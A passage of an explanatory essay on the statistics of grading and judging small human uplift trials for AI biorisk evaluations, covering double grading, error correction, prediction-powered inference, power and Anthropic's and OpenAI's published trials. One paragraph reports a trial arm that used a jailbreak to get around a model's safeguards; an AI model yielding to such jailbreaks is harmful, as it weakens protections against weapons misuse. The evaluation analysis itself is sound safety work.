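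In double grading, two people mark each result without seeing each other's marks. If their errors are independent and a result passes only when both agree, the share of failures wrongly passed falls to 4% in the AI arm and 0.25% in the control arm. The false uplift drops from 12 percentage points to 3. However, only 64% of real successes now pass, so both pass rates are too low, at 16% in the AI arm and 13% in the control arm.

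Having a third, more expert grader settle each disagreement between the first two removes most of the gap between the arms' pass rates. If this adjudicator is always right, the pass rates become 22.4% and 19.4%. The remaining 3-point gap comes from failures that both of the first two graders wrongly passed.

The graders' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though. If the same polished write-ups fool both graders, the graders agree, nobody calls the adjudicator, and the false uplift stays at 12 points. The adjudicator should also mark a random sample of the results on which the graders agreed. A higher disagreement rate in one arm is a sign that it is harder to grade. With independent errors, the two graders would disagree on 32% of results in the AI arm but only 14% in the control arm.

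A small trial may have only three or four graders, and each grader's marks form a cluster. Suppose graders' pass rates for the same work have a standard deviation of 5 points because some are more lenient than others. If two graders mark only the control arm and two others mark only the AI arm, their leniency adds a standard error of √(5²/2 + 5²/2) = 5 points to the difference, however many results they mark. If each grader marks equal numbers from both arms, general leniency cancels. The analyst can then calculate the gap between arms for each grader and compute a 95% interval from the four gaps, using 3.18 standard errors instead of 1.96. This interval accounts for differences in how much graders favour AI-assisted work, but if they all favour it equally, the interval is still centred on the wrong value.

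### Correcting each arm for its own errors

If the team knows the graders' error rates, it can work backwards from the observed pass rate to the true one:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI systems that grade other models' answers, but the formula doesn't depend on who or what does the grading. In the invented example it gives:

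control: (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15/0.75 = 20%

AI: (0.32 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.12/0.60 = 20%

The correction removes the false uplift only because it uses each arm's own error rates. If the team had pooled the arms and used the average specificity of 87.5% for both, the corrected rates would have been 11% and 29%, and the false uplift would have grown from 12 points to about 18.

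*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same thing with real data. An AI grader marked two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Applying one set of error rates to both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. This correction made the error larger and the wrong ranking look statistically significant. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimate close to zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

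That interval is so wide because the grader was poor. Its sensitivity and specificity for the first model added up to only 1.09, and random guessing would give 1. Fiedler recommends publishing both rates for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion if the rates are low or clearly differ between models. The same advice applies to the two arms of an uplift study.

### What a small calibration set costs

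The error rates have to come from somewhere. A calibration set is a group of results that have both an ordinary grade and a trusted one, for example from an expert panel. It is usually small, so its error rates are uncertain, and the interval has to include that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

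Here p is the observed pass rate among n results, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ real successes and m₀ real failures.

Suppose experts mark 50 more results from each arm, in addition to the 200 with ordinary grades only. They find 10 successes and 40 failures in each. For the AI arm:

1. The ordinary grades contribute 0.32 × 0.68/200 ≈ 0.0011.
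2. Uncertainty about specificity contributes 0.8² × 0.8 × 0.2/40 ≈ 0.0026.
3. Uncertainty about sensitivity contributes 0.2² × 0.8 × 0.2/10 ≈ 0.0006.
4. The sum is 0.0043. Dividing by 0.6² gives 0.0119, so the standard error is 10.9 points.

The same steps give 6.3 points for the control arm, and the corrected difference is 0 ± 25 points. Treating the error rates as exact would give 0 ± 13. A bootstrap also understates the uncertainty unless it resamples both the calibration set and the ordinary grades, as Fiedler does.

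For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary correct grade and one imaginary error to each count, so that ten correct grades out of ten don't imply a perfect grader. In simulations with 1,000 ordinary grades and 200 calibration results, the interval's coverage stayed close to 95%. Intervals from the raw grades almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled.

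Correcting the ordinary grades can give a valid interval and still make poor use of expert time. In the invented example, ignoring the ordinary grades and comparing the experts' 50 marks per arm directly gives 0 ± 16 points, which is more precise than the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for the correction to be more precise than the expert marks alone. Even with unlimited ordinary grades, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both to meet it. The requirement rises to about 89% when the true success rate is 20%. None of the seven AI graders they tested on comparisons between chatbots met the condition.

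### Prediction-powered inference

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the dilemma: relying on the calibration set alone gives a noisy estimate, and relying on the AI grades alone gives a biased one. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them without estimating sensitivity or specificity. For each arm,

estimate = expert average on checked results + λ × (AI average on unchecked results − AI average on checked results).

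λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose an AI system does the ordinary grading in the invented example. By luck, experts pass 12 of the 50 checked results in the AI arm, or 24%. The AI grader passes 36% of those same results but only 32% of the other 200, so the checked sample was probably a little better than average. With λ = 1, the estimate becomes 24 + (32 − 36) = 20%. The AI grader's generosity doesn't matter here, because it affects both AI averages equally.

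A refinement of the method sets λ to minimize the variance. If the AI grades correlate only weakly with the expert marks, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on those marks.

| What the team uses | Estimated uplift | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ordinary grades per arm | 12 points | ± 8.5 |
| Those grades, corrected with the 50 expert marks per arm | 0 | ± 25 |
| The 50 expert marks per arm alone | 0 | ± 16 |
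| Both, with prediction-powered inference | 0 | ± 13 |

Arawjo measures the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human marks that would give the same precision without any AI grades:

effective number = N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N)).

N_lab is the number of results that humans have marked, N is the total number of results, and ρ is the correlation between human and AI marks. In the invented example, ρ² is 0.56 in the control arm but only 0.26 in the AI arm, so 50 expert marks combined with the AI marks give about as much precision as 91 expert marks alone in the control arm and 63 in the AI arm. In Arawjo's simulations with 1,000 AI-graded results, the average gain was about 1.6 times at ρ² = 0.4 and 2.3 times at ρ² = 0.6. There was little or no gain when ρ² was below 0.2, and he advises against using the AI grader at all in that case.

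Those gains require many AI grades and a well-aligned grader. Thirty human marks and 300 AI grades with ρ² = 0.4 give about as much precision as 47 human marks, a useful but limited gain. The weight λ is also unreliable when it is estimated from 15 to 50 human marks, and the standard method can then do worse than using the human marks alone. Arawjo reduces this problem by bootstrapping the checked results to see how often the AI grader gets at least half the weight, then moving λ towards that share. Arawjo also widens the interval to allow for the uncertainty in λ.

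### High agreement is not enough

Many researchers check an AI grader against some human marks, report high agreement, and then analyse the AI grades as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated trials with no true effect to measure how often this produces false positives. With ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest when a common measure of agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers usually call "almost perfect". The rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. With pass-or-fail grades, higher agreement did reduce the false positive rate, but it could still be about 37% at an agreement of 0.81.

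A precise grader who adds a small amount to every mark in one arm will agree closely with human graders on which results are better, but the low noise makes that small amount statistically significant. With a noisier grader, the same bias may be indistinguishable from the noise.

This problem is hard to notice, as an example with real essays shows. Arawjo took 860 student essays on four topics, and trained raters had given the topics about the same average score (p = 0.47). Six AI graders from different providers also scored the essays, and Arawjo used the average of their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, these averages had an agreement of 0.66 with the human scores, which counts as "substantial". Yet the AI grades differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), because the AI graders had favoured one topic and marked another slightly too low. After the prediction-powered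 correction, p was 0.31.

Across 300 random choices of which essays to use for calibration, the corrected analysis and an analysis of the 120 human marks alone each produced a false finding 3.7% of the time. The correction's advantage over using the human marks alone is therefore its greater chance of detecting a real effect.

Grader bias can also hide an effect. In another of Arawjo's examples, which used simulated data, an AI grader gave higher grades to long answers, and the better of two systems wrote short ones. The true gain was 1.5 points out of 25, but the AI grades showed a loss of 0.08. Correcting them with 15 human marks per system brought the estimate to 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. Over 60 random draws of the simulated data, though, the correction changed the result from no effect to a gain only about 63% of the time. In an uplift study, an AI grader might give higher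 grades to long or confident answers, or to text written by a model like itself, which are all likely to be more common in the AI arm.

All nine of Arawjo's corrected tests kept their false positive rates near 5% when humans had marked a random sample. They include tests that compare two separate groups of people, the usual design of an uplift study. The human marks still have to be good, because if polished writing also fools the experts, the correction will reproduce their mistake.

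### Choosing which results to check

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the AI grader's errors on the checked results are typical of its errors on the rest. Arawjo therefore recommends choosing which results to check at random within each arm, with at least 15 per arm and preferably 30. Developers should also tune the AI grader on separate data, because adjusting its instructions until it agrees with the checked results makes its errors look smaller than they are.

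Checking only the surprising results can bias the comparison between arms. Suppose the team expects no uplift, so it rechecks every pass in the AI arm. Half of them are wrong, and correcting them lowers the pass rate from 32% to 16%. The control arm stays at 20%, so AI access now appears to make people worse at the task. But the team never looked for real successes that graders had failed in the AI arm, or for wrong passes in the control arm.

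Putting those checks into the prediction-powered formula makes the estimate worse. The AI grader passed all the checked results and none of the unchecked ones, while the experts passed half of the checked results. With λ = 1, the estimated success rate is 50 + (0 − 100) = −50%, which is impossible.

Checking every pass in both arms would be fairer but would still leave some error. In the invented example, it would give 16% in each arm and correctly show no uplift. But if AI access had really raised success from 20% to 40%, the checked rates would be 16% and 32%, and the team would report an uplift of 16 points instead of 20. Arawjo also simulated graders who check mainly suspicious or borderline results, and the corrected tests became less reliable, as the theory predicts.

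A team can concentrate its checks on surprising results if it records the probability of checking each one. For example, it could check every pass and a random quarter of the fails in both arms, then count each checked fail four times. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume the selection doesn't depend on earlier results, but that newer extensions let it adapt as results come in. The newer methods still need a selection rule, so they don't cover checking a score on a hunch that it looks wrong.

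The sensitivity and specificity correction is more flexible in that the share of real successes can differ between the calibration set and the trial, provided that graders' error rates on successes and on failures are the same in both. A team could therefore add failures to the calibration set to get a better estimate of specificity. Lee and colleagues warn that the correction can fail if length or style affects the grader and differs between the two sets. They suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, but 50 calibration results are too few to split into many groups.

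### Regrading the 85

Suppose a second grader scores the disputed 85 in the small invented trial as 58. The AI arm's total falls from 320 to 293, its average from 40 to 36.6, and the difference between the arms from 16 points to 12.6. Welch's interval for the difference narrows by about a quarter, to roughly −2 to 28. With a pass mark of 60, the AI arm goes from one pass to none, and the upper limit for its pass rate drops from 53% to 37%.

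Changing only this score is unsound, even though the second grader may be right about it. The highest mark in a group is more likely than the others to contain an error in its favour. Suppose true scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, grading errors have one of 9, and both follow bell curves. The top mark of eight is then too high by about 7.7 points on average. Regrading only that result would lower the AI arm's average by about 1 point in a typical trial, even with two unbiased graders. Regrading only the arm's lowest score would raise the average by as much.

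A single new mark also can't show why the graders disagree. The second grader may be stricter and would have taken 10 points off every other result too, except the failed run, which is already at 0. A full regrade would then give a difference of 15.1 points. Alternatively, the first grader may have given too much credit for polished writing and marked the other six completed AI-arm results 5 points too high. The difference should then be 8.9 points. The figure of 12.6 is correct only if the first grader made no other mistakes that affect the difference and the two graders are otherwise equally strict.

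An AI grader may not judge reliably here. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* notes that AI graders tend to avoid extreme categories, so one might lower a score of 85 regardless of the quality of the work.

A fair regrading plan, which the team should write before anyone sees the scores, could work like this:

1. Two graders mark every result independently, in random order, without knowing the arm or each other's mark. Each grader marks the same number of results from each arm.
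2. If their marks differ by no more than 10 points, the final score is the average.
3. If they differ by more, a third blinded grader marks the result, and the final score is the middle one of the three.
4. The third grader also marks a random sample from each arm of the results on which the first two agreed. If those marks reveal a shared error, the team regrades everything instead of changing only the sampled scores.
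5. The team publishes the difference based on each grader's marks as well as on the final scores.

If the trial is already over and the plan didn't cover disputes, new graders should mark all sixteen results under the same conditions, which costs little compared with running the trial. Prediction-powered inference would not help, because eight results per arm is below the minimum of 15 human marks, and regrading every result by hand leaves nothing to predict. The method is better suited to a red-team exercise with thousands of transcripts.

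The plan should also specify what triggers a full regrade. A team that regrades only when the uplift looks too high will lower its estimates on average, even if it regrades every result fairly.

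## Judging a small trial against a safety threshold

After grading, a developer has to decide whether the measured uplift is small enough to release the model. Some trials end with the finding that AI access made "no significant difference". With only a handful of people per arm, that finding is likely even if the AI helps a great deal.

### What eight people per arm can miss

Power is the chance that a trial will produce a statistically significant result when there is a true effect of a given size. The smallest detectable effect is the true effect at which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%. For two arms of n people whose scores have the same standard deviation σ, it is roughly

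(1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n).

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of a significant result. The table uses the t distribution, which makes the figures slightly larger when the trial arms are small. Its last column assumes normally distributed scores.

| People per arm | Smallest detectable effect | Share of the control arm that the average AI-assisted person would beat |
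|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 standard deviations | 99% |
| 8 | 1.5 | 93% |
| 25 | 0.81 | 79% |
| 77 | 0.45 | 67% |

In the invented trial, the two arms have a combined standard deviation of 17.5 points, so the smallest detectable effect is about 26 points, more than the control arm's average of 24. If the true uplift were the 16 points the trial estimated, Welch's interval would exclude zero in only about 37% of such trials.

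Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial in which 24 people with science backgrounds but no biology experience wrote plans for a virology task. They were split into three groups of eight. One group had only internet search, another had a Claude model without safeguards, and the third had a safeguarded model and a jailbreak, a technique for getting around the safeguards. The group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

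Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak makes the model much less capable. The significant gap between the two AI groups supports this, especially as the jailbreak group had an extra day to make up for technical problems. But Anthropic also described the jailbreak group as performing no better than the internet group, and eight people per group are too few to establish that. A real benefit of one standard deviation would have gone undetected about half the time.

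*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an eight-person laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024. The pilot showed no uplift, but Anthropic wrote that this wasn't strong evidence either way. If the participants were split evenly into two groups, the pilot could reliably detect only an effect of about 2.4 standard deviations or more. Everyone also did surprisingly well on the tasks, which left little room for AI access to help.

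### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 study

OpenAI's January 2024 study of GPT-4 and biological threats led to an early argument about a non-significant result. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists and 50 students and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. The participants with GPT-4 scored slightly higher on average, but the differences were not statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons.

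Such a correction matters because every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no true effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the ten must be significant at the 0.5% level.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, objected that the Bonferroni correction was inappropriate and pointed out that the biologists' gain in accuracy would have been statistically significant without it. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are related. Someone who gives more accurate answers will probably give more complete ones too, so ten such tests carry a smaller risk of a false positive than ten independent ones.

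The correction also reduces power, which in a safety study makes a dangerous effect easier to miss. With 25 people per arm, an effect of 0.81 standard deviations has an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level but only a 47% chance at the 0.5% level.

Marcus was right about which error the correction guards against, but it is also unsound to drop the correction after seeing which comparison would benefit. A better plan is to name one primary outcome in advance, test it at the full 5% level, and publish intervals for everything else. That would have settled beforehand whether the accuracy result was the main finding or a lead to follow up.

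### Reversing the burden of proof

In an ordinary test, the analyst assumes no uplift and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A safety team can instead assume that uplift is at or above a stated threshold and ask the developer for data that contradict this. The developer passes if the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for uplift lies below the threshold. Drug regulators use the same logic in non-inferiority trials, where a company must show that a new drug isn't worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin.

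For the invented trial, the upper limit is

16 + 1.85 × 8.74 ≈ 32 points,

where 1.85 is the one-sided multiple. The trial would satisfy a threshold of 40 points but not one of 20. So with a threshold of 20, the trial neither demonstrates uplift nor shows that uplift is acceptably low, and a report that mentions only the first half of this is misleading.

The next table compares two rules for clearing a model, using eight people per arm, a standard deviation of 17.5 points in each arm and a threshold of 20 points.

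| True uplift | Cleared if there is no significant uplift | Cleared if the upper limit is below 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 98% | 70% |
| 10 | 81% | 29% |
| 20 | 43% | 5% |
| 30 | 11% | 0.3% |

The usual rule clears a model right at the threshold 43% of the time. The reverse rule cuts this to 5% but fails to clear a harmless model 30% of the time. Larger trials reduce both problems. With 77 people per arm, the reverse rule would clear almost every harmless model and 97% of models with a true uplift of 10 points.

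The rules also give developers opposite incentives. If a lack of significance is enough for clearance, a smaller trial makes clearance more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains a criterion with this weakness. Before a trial of 20 biologists on creative research tasks, Anthropic registered that it would treat the results as a sign of concern only if the AI-assisted group differed significantly from the control group and at least some participants fully succeeded. The AI-assisted group scored about twice as high as the control group, but the experts judged that no plan was both highly creative and likely to work, so the trial's size didn't decide the outcome, though it could in another trial.

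How strict the test should be depends on the costs of the two errors. A false alarm means unnecessary safeguards, delay and some blocked legitimate users. A false clearance means releasing a dangerous model without enough protection. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, extra safeguards are worthwhile when

q × (cost of a false clearance) > (1 − q) × (cost of a false alarm).

If a false clearance is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, this holds whenever q is above 1/21, or about 5%. The conventional 5% test with 80% power roughly reverses that weighting, since it allows a 5% chance of a false alarm but a 20% chance of missing the effect the trial was designed to find. Nobody knows the true ratio for a weapons-related harm, but it is hard to think of a reason to treat a false clearance as the less harmful error.

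### Ratios with a small denominator

Developers often state thresholds as ratios. In the invented trial, the ratio is 40/24, or about 1.7. The control average has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the range within two standard errors is 18.5 to 29.5. Dividing 40 by each end of that range gives ratios of 2.2 and 1.4. This calculation leaves out uncertainty in the AI arm.

Suppose the task were harder, so that the control arm averaged 6 and the AI arm 22. The difference would still be 16 points, but the ratio would rise to 3.7. With the same standard error, the control average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 11.5, so the ratio could be from 1.9 to 44.

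Fieller's method gives an interval that allows for uncertainty in both averages. It keeps every ratio ρ for which

|AI average − ρ × control average| ≤ t × √(se_AI² + ρ² × se_control²).

This gives a range of 0.85 to 2.7 for the invented trial. The range for the harder version has no upper limit, because the data are consistent with a control average of zero.

The highest possible ratio of treatment score to control score depends on the control group. If scores can't exceed 100%, a control average of 50% limits the ratio to 2, while a control average of 10% allows it to reach 10. A threshold of "five times" therefore means different things in different trials. Stating the threshold as a difference in points, or as the share of people who complete the task, avoids this problem.

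### Anthropic's 2025 planning trial

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes the results of a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to work. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

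The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. It had judged that an uplift of at least 5 times, or a raw gain of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, and that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

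Anthropic did not publish individual scores, exact group sizes, any exclusions or an interval for the ratio. It also did not define the "±", and what the trial shows depends heavily on its meaning. The table gives Fieller intervals for the ratio under three possible meanings, assuming nine people per group.

| If "±" is | Opus 4 (2.53 times) | Sonnet 4 (1.70 times) |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation of the scores | 1.8 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
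| A 95% margin for the average | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| The standard error of the average | 1.0 or more, no upper limit | 0.6 or more, no upper limit |

The estimate for Opus 4 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to the threshold to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against weapons-related misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic interpreted the estimate correctly, because the upper limit is above 2.8 whichever measure of uncertainty the "±" represents.

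Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the ASL-3 bar, but the trial supports this only if the "±" is a standard deviation. Anthropic tested an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4, which it thought was probably less capable than the released one, so the released model's uplift may have been higher. Anthropic also based its decision on other evidence, including expert red-teaming and automated tests.

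In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI noticed that the upper threshold might be impossible to reach. Five times a control score of 25% is 125%, and Anthropic hadn't said whether scores could exceed 100%. The alternative threshold has the same problem, because adding 0.8 to 25% gives 105%. If 100% was the maximum, the highest possible ratio was 4, and no result in this trial could have reached either threshold. In that case, Anthropic could have learned something only from the 2.8 threshold.

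### The virology protocol trials

In later trials, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs to write a detailed virology protocol. Graders scored each protocol and counted its critical failures out of a possible 18, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The group sizes for these trials come from Anthropic's later system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | People with AI | People in control | Days allowed | Average critical failures |
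|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | not published | not published | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 5.8, later given as 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | the same 6 | 3 | 4.3 |

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent, without a human participant, and these averaged 4.0 failures. Anthropic did not give a method for calculating intervals for any of the groups, or say whether it had excluded anyone or whether graders knew who had used AI. The small control group also limits the comparison, because comparing twelve people with six gives about the same precision as comparing eight with eight.

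Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 set two warning signs before the trial: an average score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average. The results were 1.97 times and 5.8 failures. The AI group's average score was 0.668, which implies a control average of about 0.339. The ratio would have reached 2 if the AI group had averaged 0.678, which would have required only one of its ten participants to score 0.1 higher. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group, the interval for the ratio would run from roughly 1.4 to 2.7.

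The ratio also understates how much the results had changed since Opus 4. In the Opus 4 trial, the average score with AI access was 0.498 and the ratio was 1.82, which implies a control average of 0.274. The raw gain from AI access rose by almost half between the two trials, from 0.22 to 0.33, while the ratio rose by only 8%. The control group for Opus 4.5 had twice as many days and did better, which lowered the ratio. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, but the longer time limit helped keep the ratio below 2.

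When Anthropic published its results for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it gave the Opus 4.5 score as 0.61 instead of 0.668, without explaining the change. That revision is far larger than the margin by which Opus 4.5 had scored below the threshold.

At the same time, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. It had warned earlier that the original thresholds were very conservative and might change, and after consulting experts it decided that 1.8 better reflected the difficulty of turning a written protocol into laboratory work. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose average of 6.6 was above both thresholds. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have triggered a warning under the old threshold but was well above the new one.

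Anthropic published no interval for the average of 4.3 critical failures, but it gave enough detail to put limits on one. The best Mythos Preview protocol had two critical failures, and all but two of the 12 participants had at least four. If each participant had a whole number of failures, these figures put the standard deviation between about 0.9 and 2.5. The 95% t-interval then extends between 0.5 and 1.6 failures either side of the average. Even the narrowest possible interval includes the old threshold of 4.5, so the trial couldn't have settled whether Mythos Preview was on the dangerous side of it.

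The comparison with the new threshold of 1.8 failures is much clearer. If the true average were 1.8 or less, at most 45% of people could have four or more failures, because 0.45 × 4 = 1.8. At least ten of the 12 participants had that many, which would then happen less than 1% of the time. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain why Mythos Preview missed the new threshold, and the remaining question is whether 1.8 is the right threshold.

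As with the pass mark in the invented trial, the share of people who succeed may matter more here than the average. None of the 12 participants produced a protocol without a critical failure, but the exact 95% interval for the share who succeed runs from 0% to 26%.

The improvement from 6.6 failures to 4.3 is also less certain than it looks. Anthropic claimed a statistically significant advantage for Mythos Preview over the internet group, but only a better average than Opus 4.6. Assuming both AI groups had the same standard deviation, it would have to be below about 2.6 for the interval around the difference of 2.3 to exclude zero. Anthropic had already published the figure for Opus 4.6 in February, so the two groups probably took part at different times, in which case random assignment wouldn't make them comparable. In the same table, Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, a reminder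 of how much time limits and chance differences in who was recruited can matter.

An unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 2*, gives the average score of the internet (control) group as 0.27, taken from a chart. With that average, the ratio for Opus 4.6 is 0.52/0.27, or about 1.9. If one of the six control participants had scored 0.1 lower, the ratio would have been above 2.

### Whether to act on evidence this thin

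Anthropic's case for acting on such trials holds even if the estimates are imprecise. In explaining why it takes biological risk seriously, the company described the harm as improbable but unusually severe. It said it applied the ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out meaningful help to people with basic scientific training. It acknowledged that written plans are imperfect stand-ins for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill. But it argued that the trials made the danger plausible, and that the safeguards blocked only a narrow class of information. This fits the calculation above, in which a modest probability of danger is enough to justify safeguards whose burden is small compared with the harm.

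Ho and Berg reviewed biological risk evaluations from eight AI developers and concluded that these didn't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop weapons. They still thought Anthropic's decision was largely justified, because the evaluations couldn't rule out that possibility either. Their main complaint was secrecy about the evaluations. The range of a score can be published safely, unlike some other details, and without such information outsiders have to trust a company that has a commercial reason to find less risk.

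The argument for precaution is harder to apply to the next level of safeguards. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 did not need them, but admitted that this was less clear than it would like. A ratio of 1.97 can't justify that judgement, because the upper limit is almost certainly above 2. The average of nearly six critical failures is better support. A developer that treats an uncertain result as grounds for caution at one level should explain why a similar result is good enough for clearance at the next. Here, that explanation has to come from the critical failures and expert opinion.

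Expert opinion can also rest on too small a sample. In September 2026, an outside review of the public evidence on a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably couldn't replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. But the reviewers objected that this finding depended too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. They also criticised the lack of any outside assessment of Anthropic's unpublished evidence on these risks, and suspected that the model had too little computing time in one automated test to show its full ability.

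The number of experts matters even when they all agree. Suppose one in three qualified experts would judge that a model gives a dangerous level of help, and that experts form their opinions independently. The chance that nobody on a panel holds that view is 30% with three experts, 2.6% with nine, and 0.5% with 13.

Anthropic had decided that top marks for uplift from at least a third of the experts, and from at least three of them, would be a meaningful sign that Mythos Preview could plausibly help with new weapons. None of more than a dozen experts gave the top mark, which is fairly strong evidence that fewer than a third of such experts would. Only two experts tested the model on chemical weapons, so their ratings alone could not have met the three-expert minimum.

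The reviewers recommended recruiting more experts and developing new automated tests. More experts would reduce the uncertainty from a small panel but wouldn't correct a mistaken view shared by most specialists. Even if a model passes many automated tests, we may still not know how much it would help a person.

Other developers were publishing even less. When the Future of Life Institute compared seven AI companies in July 2025, it listed only one human uplift trial, Anthropic's planning trial. Critics can dispute Anthropic's thresholds and undefined margins because the company published them. If Anthropic is then criticized more harshly than companies with no trials, developers have a reason to stop publishing, so it makes sense to ask the other six for their numbers too.
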